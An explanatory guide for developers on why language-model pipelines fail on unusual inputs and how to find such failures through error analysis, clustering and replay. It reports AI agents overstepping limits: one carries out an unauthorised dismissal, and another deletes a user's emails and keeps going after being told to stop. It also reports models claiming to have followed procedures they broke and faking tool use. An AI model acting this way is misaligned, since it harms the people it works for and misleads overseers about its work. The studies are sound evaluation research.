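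Their experiment varied the instructions and the answer format, not the spelling or tone of the questions. For strong models, other evidence supports them on wording and layout. Golsefid accepted answers in several formats and found little effect on o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Brittlebench*, the worst of several paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, though it lowered the score of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning by 5.7.

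Rigid scoring can't explain the medical results as easily. In *The Medium is the Message*, Llama-3-8B extracted the recommendation from each free-text answer, so an unexpected phrase wouldn't automatically count as a change. A model this small surely made mistakes, but random mistakes would also have affected the repeated runs used as a baseline for measuring extra changes in advice.

A judge that compares answers by meaning is also a language model with a prompt, so wording can affect its verdicts too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the prompt changed which of two answers the judge usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found no wording that worked best across tasks. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how often a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings, and notes that a judge can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. However, checking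 an answer against a known solution is easier than choosing the better of two answers, and Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with people on the easier task.

For a developer, an error in the answer's format may matter as much as an error in its meaning. If the next step in the email pipeline expects the category "billing" and the model returns "Billing enquiry", the software may reject an answer that a person would accept. Priya's email could then go to the wrong queue, or to none, even though the model chose the right category.

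## Why does a model misapply a rule it can state?

A model can also make mistakes on text that is perfectly clear. Suppose the firm adds a rule to its prompt: "Mark the email as urgent if the sender asks for action within 24 hours." On 4 June this email arrives:

> From: Tom Okafor
>
> Sorry for the slow reply. Leeds is fine, and there's no hurry.
>
> On 4 May, Helen Marsh wrote:
>
> > Which warehouse should we use? Please let me know today.

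The model marks it as urgent, yet if a developer asks what the rule is, the model repeats the rule word for word. The only request for quick action is from Helen, who works for the firm and wrote it a month ago. A careful person would see that Tom wants nothing within 24 hours, so this is a generalisation failure.

### Stating a rule and applying it

The model can state the rule just by copying a sentence from its prompt, but to apply it, the model has to work out who the sender is, which requests are his and how soon he wants an answer. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to classify, write or edit examples of a concept they had just defined. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes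 out a correct algorithm and then fails to follow it.

Sometimes the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't reach a decision. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, found that models sometimes identified the test result that determined the right drug but then listed several treatments without choosing one. This gap was 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus and 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini committed to a treatment more readily but often chose the wrong one, so its lower figure doesn't indicate better judgement.

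A model's account of what it did is also unreliable. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. One handbook required laboratory results from the previous six months. The result on file was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Nearly every failed run ended with a similar claim, often citing the sections the model had broken. Asking a model to quote a rule is therefore a poor way to check whether it applied the rule.

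### Testing one cause at a time

A developer can look for the cause of an error by changing one thing and running the email again several times.

| Possible cause | Change to make |
|---|---|
| Related but irrelevant text | Replace Helen's message with an unrelated one of the same length |
| Input length | Replace Helen's message with blank space, then vary the amount |
| Position | Put Tom's sentences below Helen's message |
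| Conflicting instructions | Remove wording about how to treat the email, such as "URGENT" in a subject line |
| Many rules or exceptions | Remove every other rule from the prompt |
| Pull towards a familiar answer | Rename the category from "urgent" to "Q" |

If replacing Helen's message with an unrelated one corrects the answer, the content of her message was probably the problem. If the model still marks the email as urgent when given only Tom's sentences, the developer has to look for another cause. An error can have more than one cause, so it helps to try the same changes on a batch of similar emails before drawing a conclusion.

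### Related text does more harm than unrelated text

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *Lost in the Noise*, using 2,766 questions from 11 existing tests. Models answered each question with nothing added, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with text a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The researchers filtered out any additions that helped.

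Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average across the 11 tests was 80% with nothing added, 74% with a random document, 67% with a random chat and 57% with related text. Lee and colleagues use a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, so some of their results look more dramatic. Their largest reported fall, about 80%, is for a small model whose score on one customer-service test dropped from 10.2% to 0.8%. That model's ordinary average still fell by 45%.

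The drop in scores also depended heavily on the task. Related text lowered Gemini's score on competition mathematics by only 4.5 points, but its scores on two tests that require combining facts from several documents fell from 84% to 33% and from 87% to 37%. Extracting facts from an email is closer to those two tests than to mathematics, because the answer has to come from the text and similar text can be mistaken for it. Helen's message is especially distracting because it contains a sentence that would satisfy the rule if Tom had written it that morning.

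Tools such as a search function raised the models' scores on clean inputs but lowered them on inputs with added text. Lee and colleagues suggest that models with tools rely too heavily on whatever they retrieve, and that an early mistake carries over into later steps. The models date from 2025, so the scores of the best current ones may well drop less.

### Does length matter on its own?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the effect of input length from that of distraction. They put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem exactly. At the full length, Llama-3.1-8B did this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy in answering them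 fell by 24.2%.

The essays used as filler in that experiment might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues tried blank space instead. They then blocked the model from using the filler, so the only difference from the short version was the distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy still fell by 21 points on the multiple-choice questions, and from 97% to 47% on adding three numbers from a list.

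Distance wasn't the whole explanation either. When the researchers put the information next to the question, with 30,000 tokens of blank space before both, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral 7B up to 17. Earlier research had found that models use information less well in the middle of a long input than at either end, but here the information was near the end.

Both models are small, and larger ones did much better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost seven points on school arithmetic, one on the multiple-choice questions and none on adding numbers. Gemini 2.0 gained six points on school arithmetic. Length alone is therefore unlikely to make a strong model misread an email of a few hundred words, though it could contribute to errors on threads of tens of thousands of tokens.

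### When the email contains its own instructions

Suppose Marta Lindqvist writes "URGENT" in the subject line of an email asking for a catalogue by the end of next week. The email isn't urgent under the firm's rule, so the model has to put the developers' instruction above her label.

Panavas and colleagues describe a more serious conflict. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, and only in writing. The inbox contained an order from a vice-president, who was not one of the two, to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway.

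Panavas and colleagues did not run the same task without the vice-president's email, so this case can't show how much difference the conflict made. Golsefid's arithmetic experiment is better evidence, because adding conflicting instructions lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the same problems.

Prompting the model to ignore every instruction in an email would cause other errors. In some of the handbook tasks, the handbook's author had emailed a legitimate change to a procedure, and a model that ignored it would fail. The firm also needs to record customers' instructions, such as a request to hold an order. The prompt has to specify which decisions a sender can influence and which only the firm can make.

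### Many rules at once

A working prompt may contain dozens of rules. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as writing product descriptions, and varied how many they put in one prompt. Models met requirements 98.7% of the time when the prompt contained only one. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but compliance also fell for others that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

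Small failure rates on individual rules compound, as they do across the steps of a pipeline. If a model meets each of 19 requirements 85% of the time, and failures are independent, it meets all 19 only about 5% of the time. At 98.7% each, it would meet them all 78% of the time. This compounding helps explain the low scores on the handbook tasks, which had about 13 criteria each and counted a run as passed only if it met all of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of runs. Allowing one missed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%.

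Models also make errors with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of models that check conversations against a written policy, found that as the policies became more complex, errors shifted from plain rules to exceptions and then to conditional rules. Some of this was inevitable, since a policy without exceptions can't produce errors about them. But models also often applied an exception because one phrase looked relevant, and missed the context that ruled it out. For example, if requests from suppliers don't count as urgent unless they concern a delivery that day, a model might wrongly withhold the urgent label from a customer's request that mentions "our supplier".

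A model can also find all the facts it needs and still combine them incorrectly. In one of the handbook tasks, certain accounting entries over $5,000 needed a manager's approval. Opus 4.8 found the approval message for a $7,500 entry and looked up who had posted the message. The poster was the junior analyst who had incurred the expense, but partway through its reasoning the model misidentified him as the finance controller and cleared the entry. The prompt and the input were adequate, and a shorter email would not have helped.

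### What rare training data explains

A lack of similar examples in the training data can explain some odd failures, but not necessarily all of them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on how models handle information that appears rarely in training. A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers so that each next token in the training text becomes more probable. If a fact makes up a share *p* of that text, the expected adjustment towards it is proportional to *p*, and adjustments for more common material can overwrite it. The model then often gives a common answer a higher probability than the rare correct one. In the survey's example, a model might predict that a particular person born in 18th-century France was a peasant.

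This explanation works well when the task requires rare knowledge. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt included the relevant signs. The same explanation probably also covers why a model might change Osornio to Osorio.

Tom's email requires no rare knowledge. Its words are common, the rule is in the prompt and the dates are in the text. A rare combination might still explain the failure, since few training texts pair a month-old request with a rule about urgency. Badhe and colleagues describe failures of this kind, such as models that know two languages but have trouble when a writer mixes them. But almost any input is rare if a developer describes it in enough detail, so this version of the explanation is very hard to disprove and gives the developer little idea of what to fix.

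Rare data may still contribute indirectly. Du and colleagues connect the effect of length to earlier research that attributes such effects to some positions appearing in training more often than others. If that is the cause, a model could struggle with a familiar problem just because it appears in an unfamiliar position.

A model's tendency to give familiar answers can also affect tasks that need no rare facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that suggest moves suited to games they saw in training but wrong for the current board. People who write "please let me know today" usually do want a quick answer, so a model may label Tom's email based on that association without checking who wrote the words or when. Renaming the category "Q" can test for this because the letter has no connection with urgency. If the errors disappear, the word "urgent" probably contributed to them.

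*HANDBOOK.md* changes details such as spending limits and named managers from task to task, so a model that relies on what such policies usually contain will get some answers wrong. The same could happen at a firm whose definition of "urgent" differs from the usual one.

### Requirements the prompt never stated

Sometimes a model appears to misapply a rule because the developers didn't write what they meant. Suppose Tom writes at 6 p.m. on Friday and asks for an answer by 9 a.m. on Monday. That is 63 hours away, so his email isn't urgent under the rule as written. If the developers meant working hours, they will see "not urgent" as a mistake, even though the model followed their rule.

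Models meet some requirements that the prompt doesn't state. Yang and colleagues counted a requirement as reliably met if at least 98% of outputs satisfied it. When the prompt left a requirement out, models reached that level in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers when the weather is bad. Edge cases often depend on conditional requirements, so developers who rely on the model to supply unstated requirements will tend to see failures on inputs they didn't anticipate.

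A model's default behaviour can also change between versions. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, a later version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than an earlier one. A developer might conclude that the later version was worse at following instructions, although the prompt had never asked for skimmable text.

Clearer wording can reduce errors but doesn't eliminate them. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested 95 of a company's guidelines on five confidentiality agreements, and the company's legal team verified the correct answers. Accuracy was 76.1% with the original guidelines and 84.4% when the prompt also included a tightened version of each rule. Adding a plain summary instead raised accuracy to 83.0%, so most of the improvement may come from restating the rule briefly, and only a little from making it more exact.

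*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, includes a way to check whether the written policy supports the expected answer. A judge model reads the rules, the facts of a case and the expected answer, and decides whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or concerns something they don't cover. If the answer follows, the software removes the rules the judge relied on and runs the judge again. The answer should no longer follow, but it should still follow if the same number of randomly chosen rules are removed instead.

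In one contract-compliance task, the policy's definitions were narrower than those behind the expected answers, so even a model that followed the policy perfectly would lose marks. Checking the expected answers against the written rule would catch this. It would also catch the problem with Tom's Friday email, where the label the developers expect contradicts the rule they wrote.

### The agent that lost its instruction

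A rule can also disappear from the model's input partway through a job. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent archived and deleted hundreds of them. It kept going after she messaged it to stop, until she ran to her computer and shut it down. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

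Yue blamed *compaction*, in which the software replaces a session's earlier history with a summary when the model's context window fills up. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that her instruction existed only in the chat, and that the emails the agent read took up space in the same window. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the summary left out her instruction.

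Her explanation is plausible but unproven. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and wasn't sure she had found them all. When she questioned the agent afterwards, it said it remembered her rule and had broken it, but this is weak evidence against her explanation because she had repeated the rule in her question.

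In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it received a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%).

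Most of these deletions were due to the summary rather than to a misapplied rule, because a careful person who had only the summary wouldn't have known to ask first. But when the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One possible reason is that a summary could also change the task. In the session Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

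In broader tests with histories of about 100,000 tokens, language models were also more likely to keep an instruction in their summaries when it came near the end, close to the request for a summary. Halving the length of the history made them more likely to keep instructions from the start and middle, but not those from the end. This supports the researchers' view that distance from the request matters.

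Stronger models lose instructions too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 build software under three rules, one of which banned internet access. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. Compacting more often barely changed either model's scores, because an agent can recover most of what it needs to finish the work by rereading its files. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. A developer who checks only whether the agent finished the job could easily miss that instructions were lost.

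## How can developers find out what inputs they receive?

Developers can't test for forwarded emails or scanned invoices until they know the pipeline receives them. In their current guide, Shankar and Husain recommend starting with *error analysis*, which means reading traces, noting what went wrong and sorting the notes into failure modes. They report spending 60% to 80% of development time in their own projects on error analysis and evaluation, mostly on understanding failures rather than building automatic checks.

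### Reading traces and counting failures

Shankar and Husain suggest starting with about 100 diverse traces. An AI agent can pick them by grouping similar traces and choosing some from each group. Someone who knows the business should then read at least the first 30 without the agent's suggestions, because seeing them early can bias what the reader notices. After that, the agent searches the remaining traces for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

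The reader writes a free note about the first thing that went wrong in each trace, since later errors often follow from it. A checklist written in advance can make people overlook problems that aren't on it. The notes should include faults that have nothing to do with the model, such as a missing feature, and the search for causes can wait. The reader then groups similar notes into failure modes and counts them. For the email pipeline, the result might look like this:

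| Note on one trace | Failure mode | Traces out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "'Delete this message' isn't a request, it's the legal notice" | Lists standard notices as requests | 9 |
| "Our colleague only forwarded this" | Names the forwarder as the sender | 6 |
| "Says £4,200, but the model never got the PDF" | Attachment missing from the input | 4 |
| "Elon Musk isn't a customer" | Returns a public figure from the body as the sender | 2 |

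The most common failure isn't necessarily the one to fix first. Overpaying Marta Lindqvist's invoice by £350 is worse than listing an unnecessary request. The counts also don't measure how often the pipeline fails on ordinary traffic, because a sample chosen for diversity has a higher proportion of unusual emails.

The reader stops when new traces no longer reveal failure modes or change existing ones, a point that qualitative researchers call *saturation*. This is a sensible way to limit reading time, but it is weak evidence that nothing is left to find. In the inbox described earlier, 200 unusual kinds of email together make up a tenth of traffic, so someone who read 100 random emails would see only about ten of those kinds.

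### Choosing which traces to read

Shankar and Husain compare five ways of choosing traces, listed here from most exploratory to most targeted. The examples apply their points to the email pipeline.

| Method | Emails it selects | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any email, with equal probability | A small batch misses rare kinds |
| Clustering | Some from each group of similar emails | Groups based on topic may hide a difference in form, such as forwarding |
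| Extreme values | The longest threads or slowest runs | A long thread may be fine, while a short email with a one-word name fails |
| Classifier | Emails that a model flags as likely failures | It favours failures it already knows how to find |
| User feedback | Emails whose senders complained | A supplier who was overpaid may say nothing |

They advise starting with the exploratory methods and relying more on targeted ones as the team learns what to look for. Every batch should still include some random traces, in case the other methods miss some failures. To study the "Dear Elon" error, a developer could search for emails that mention public figures. That would turn up plenty of examples but wouldn't show how common the error is.

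### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A random sample can also show roughly how much of the traffic is still unfamiliar. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, is the share of sampled inputs whose type appears exactly once. If a developer sorts 1,000 random emails into types and 18 are the only ones of their type, about 1.8% of future emails will be of types not yet seen, or about 90 a day at 5,000 emails a day.

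This works because comparing the next email with the sample is much like comparing each sampled email with the other 999. For 18 of the 1,000 emails, none of the others is of the same type, so the next email has about an 18 in 1,000 chance of being a new type.

The mathematics is short. Suppose type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all emails, and the developer reads *n* of them. The chance that type *i* appears exactly once is *n* *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by *n* gives the expected value of the estimate:

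Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that type *i* doesn't appear at all is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, so the expected share of traffic that belongs to unseen types is:

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

The two sums are almost equal when *n* is large. In the inbox with 200 unusual kinds, 100 random emails would include about ten unusual ones, nearly all of different kinds. The estimate would be close to 10%, and the true share of emails that belong to unseen kinds would be about 9.5%.

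The estimate assumes that the developer drew the emails independently and at random from the same distribution as future emails. Fifty messages from one thread don't count as fifty independent draws. A sample chosen for diversity includes too many one-off types, which makes the estimate of the unseen share too high. Even with a proper sample, a count of 18 is small enough that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to nearly 3%.

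The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If "forwarded email" is one type, a thousand emails will probably include it many times. If types are as narrow as "forwarded email from a Dutch supplier with two scanned attachments", almost every email will be the only one of its type, and the estimate will approach 100%. Developers should choose types that might need different handling and apply the definitions consistently. The estimate doesn't show what the unseen types are, or whether the pipeline would fail on them.

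### Mapping a whole inbox automatically

Reading 1,000 emails takes a day or more, so several systems use models to sort much larger collections. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Applied to email, its method would work like this:

1. A model answers a fixed question about each email, such as "What does the sender want?" Ordinary code records simpler facts, such as the email's length.
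2. Another model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called k-means places a chosen number of centre points among the embeddings and assigns each email to the nearest. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
4. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
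5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that "asks for a copy of an invoice" might sit under "billing".

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, mostly for the first step, in which a small model reads every conversation.

The question asked in the first step largely determines what the map shows. If the question is "What does the sender want?", Priya Nair's request for an invoice would fall in the same group whether she sent it herself or a colleague forwarded it. To find the features that make emails hard to process, developers could instead ask how many people's words an email contains. They can count attachments and quoted messages with ordinary code, which costs almost nothing.

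An email with two requests causes a different problem, because Clio puts each conversation in only one group. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) describes a system that splits a support chat into separate concerns before grouping them. The same approach would put Priya's question about the payment date in one group and her request for the invoice in another.

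*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a way to analyze traces of AI agents, which can contain hundreds of steps, using less compute. Taxi, a system from the security company Rival, computes an embedding for every step and groups the steps without having a language model read each one. Users can also search the full text, which helps because many failures leave recognizable text such as an error message. A search for "Forwarded message" would immediately find some forwarded emails but miss those in other languages or formats. For categories that depend on meaning, Taxi can use a classifier that needs little compute to choose among written definitions, though Dar hasn't yet tested that part across the whole system.

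### How reliable are the groups?

Clio's published checks suggest that it identifies topics well. Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 200 summaries by hand and judged 96% accurate. They also checked 5,904 assignments to groups and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there. In a larger test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats into the right one of 20 broad categories. That test was easier than finding the categories in unfamiliar inputs, because the researchers gave Clio the 20 categories and had generated the chats to fit them.

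The most common fault in the summaries was that they sometimes left out some of the user's requests in long conversations about several topics. This matters a good deal for email. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is better suited to describing common inputs.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics, because the original study did not validate groups based on judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a difference in size between two groups may not mean much. Anthropic recommends using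 a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the open-ended groups to show what each category contains.

A badly worded question can also make a model report problems that don't exist. If developers ask "What mistake did the pipeline make?" about every email, the model will find a mistake in every email. Anthropic advises adding an option such as "nothing notable". Its outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations they could read. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, where casual and creative use is less common. A firm that can read some of its own emails would do better to test its questions on those.

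Models can also group a reader's notes into failure modes, with mixed results. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) found that simply asking a model to group error notes worked for small sets and strong models, but failed for larger sets or weaker models. In one case, the system grouped "wrong topping" and "wrong variables" under "entity mislabeling", which is too vague to show a developer what to fix. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) had GPT-4.1 label items one at a time, reusing an existing label or creating a new one. The groups changed with the order of the items, and one whole set of shopping sessions was put in a single group.

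Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole procedure, from writing notes to deciding when to stop, in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*. Their system reads traces in batches and stops after two consecutive batches add almost no new categories. On three sets of agent traces, it found 74% to 91% of the failure types that experts had found by hand. Its categories also covered the experts' explanations of individual failures in 58% to 88% of cases. A language model decided what counted as a match, so these figures also depend on its judgement.

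The system also proposed categories that weren't on the experts' lists. Some were useful, such as one for agents that announce a change of plan and never carry it out. But Lu and colleagues instructed the system to merge new categories into existing ones wherever possible, which may partly explain why new ones became rarer. So an automatic stopping point is no better evidence that the list is complete than a stopping point chosen by a person.

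A system's own traces are a better starting point than lists of failure modes from other products. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) found that categories derived automatically from a system's traces matched experts' labels better than a benchmark's hand-made list did. This supports reading the firm's own emails before borrowing a list from elsewhere.

### Searching for slices with many errors

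Once developers know which outputs are wrong, they can search for the inputs that cause errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an *error slice* as a subset whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold, and whose members are as similar as possible. Suppose a team checks the outputs for 1,000 emails and finds 50 errors, a rate of 5%. If 12 of those errors come from the 40 forwarded emails, the error rate for forwarded emails is 30%, so they are an error slice at any threshold below 25 percentage points.

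Without the similarity requirement, a search could return all 50 wrong emails as one group, which would have an error rate of 100% but would not help explain the errors. *Domino* (2022) set the same two requirements for slices and noted that earlier evaluations of search methods were qualitative, synthetic or small, because few public datasets label the slices on which a model does badly.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a way to explain each group of failures. The method embeds each question together with a description of the model's error, groups the embeddings, and sets aside failures that don't fit any group. For failures near the edge of a group, it finds a similar case that the model handled correctly. Another model then compares the failures with these successes to describe what the failures have in common. For Tom Okafor's email about Elon Musk, a good contrast would be an almost identical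 email without a celebrity's name.

A search over many slices will find some that appear to fail unusually often just by chance. If every email has the same 5% chance of failing and the software examines 500 separate groups of ten, about six groups will contain three or more errors. Those groups will appear to have a failure rate of at least 30%, even though their emails are no more likely to fail than any others. Developers should therefore check a suspected slice on new emails before changing the prompt.

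Developers may not need to label many emails to define a slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had software choose which errors a person should label next, usually those it classified with the least confidence. On several slices of a toxic-comment test, this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. But people had already defined those slices, which makes them easier to find than slices nobody has thought of.

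### Replaying old inputs through a new model

Past inputs can also help predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. Software takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or lying about using a tool. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates of misbehaviour with those in the simulated replies.

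OpenAI's study, published in June 2026, drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of its GPT-5 series. The summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something.

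When the rate of a forbidden kind of content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were better for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed a lot, but a developer can't know in advance which behaviours those will be, so the overall result is the fairer guide to a forecast's accuracy.

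Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, rather than from changes in what users wrote. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. An email pipeline that only extracts fields is easier to reproduce than ChatGPT, because developers can run stored emails through the real parser and the new model, as long as the test can't send replies.

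Developers cannot reliably detect very rare behaviour in a sample of real traffic. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring a known behaviour at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues could rule out entirely new kinds of misbehaviour after release only at higher rates. They assumed they would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in their audit of about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in one in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. By the same standard, a firm that replays one day's 5,000 emails can expect to find only failures that affect at least one email in 250.

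Replay also can't include inputs that nobody has sent yet. If the firm announces that customers can now email photographs of damaged goods, the messages replayed from last month will contain few such photographs. The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments, and traffic from other companies' software, so it gives no direct evidence about a pipeline like the firm's.

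### When the inputs change

*Drift* is a change in the input distribution over time. It can alter the mix of familiar emails, as when complaints increase after Christmas, or it can introduce new types. Either can make an old sample misleading. Suppose a Good–Turing estimate from June puts unseen types at 1.8% of emails, and in July the firm starts selling to private customers. If their emails make up 10% of July's traffic and are all of new types, the unseen share is now about 11.6%.

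Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it changed when a new model replaced it. OpenAI's updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers still think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts than the longer periods they used. When they replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Those conversations were older but also came from a different group of users, so age alone may not account for the difference.

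Developers who sort incoming emails into categories can miss changes in what people send if they never update those categories. In its simplest mode, Taxi assigns each new step to the nearest existing group, and Dar acknowledges that old categories can give a misleading view of new data. A photograph of a broken chair might end up under "delivery questions" because no existing group is closer. Taxi's classifier can instead return "none of these", and a rise in that result would be a useful warning that the inputs are changing. Developers can also track measures each week, such as the share of emails with attachments or the number of languages.

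Shankar and Husain recommend reviewing at least 100 fresh traces in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual traces a week between cycles. A new prompt, a new model or a sudden rise in complaints calls for another review straight away. A stable system may need only a monthly review.

### When developers may not read the emails

Customer emails can contain bank details, medical information or complaints about named employees, so the developers may not be allowed to read them. Shankar and Husain would first look for real data that the team can inspect, such as emails from a customer who agrees to share them. If there is none, they suggest working with people who already have access. For example, if an accounts clerk corrects £4,200 to £3,850 before paying Marta's invoice, the firm could record the correction without showing the invoice to a developer.

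Developers can also remove or replace personal details, but this can remove the cause of a failure. If software changes Osornio to Smith, the pipeline will probably copy the name correctly and the developer will never see the error. Another rare surname would be a better replacement. Software that removes names can also miss unusual ones, so somebody with permission to read the originals should check the result. Invented emails provide little evidence about what real people send, so Shankar and Husain treat them as a last resort.

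Systems like Clio summarize inputs without showing anyone the original text. Clio prompts its models to leave out private details, drops groups with too few people and has another model check the remaining summaries. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the originals and in none of the final summaries. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could extract private medical details from summaries made by a local copy of Clio. An outside team that Anthropic asked to audit its published summaries could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit didn't adequately rule out their attack.

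This privacy protection makes the comprehension gap harder to close, because the rule that drops small groups also removes rare kinds of email, including those with the one customer name that the pipeline always gets wrong. A firm that uses such summaries still needs someone with permission to read a random sample of the original emails.

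## Why does an average score hide rare failures?

Developers who know how common each kind of email is in their inbox can combine those shares with failure rates from testing. Suppose the firm receives three kinds of email. One is the attachment-only email, in which everything the pipeline needs is in the attached file.

| Slice | Share of emails | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate | Share of all failures |
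|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 0.5% | 0.475% | 43% |
| Forwarded | 4% | 8% | 0.320% | 29% |
| Attachment-only | 1% | 30% | 0.300% | 27% |

The overall failure rate is each slice's share of the traffic times its failure rate, summed over all slices. Here it is about 1.1%. The pipeline is right about 98.9% of the time even though it gets nearly a third of attachment-only emails wrong. Forwarded and attachment-only emails together make up 5% of the traffic but 57% of the failures.

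A team that compares only averages can also choose the wrong model. Suppose a new model lowers the failure rate on plain emails to 0.2% but raises it on attachment-only emails to 50%. The overall rate falls slightly, to 1.0%, so the team would switch to the new model.

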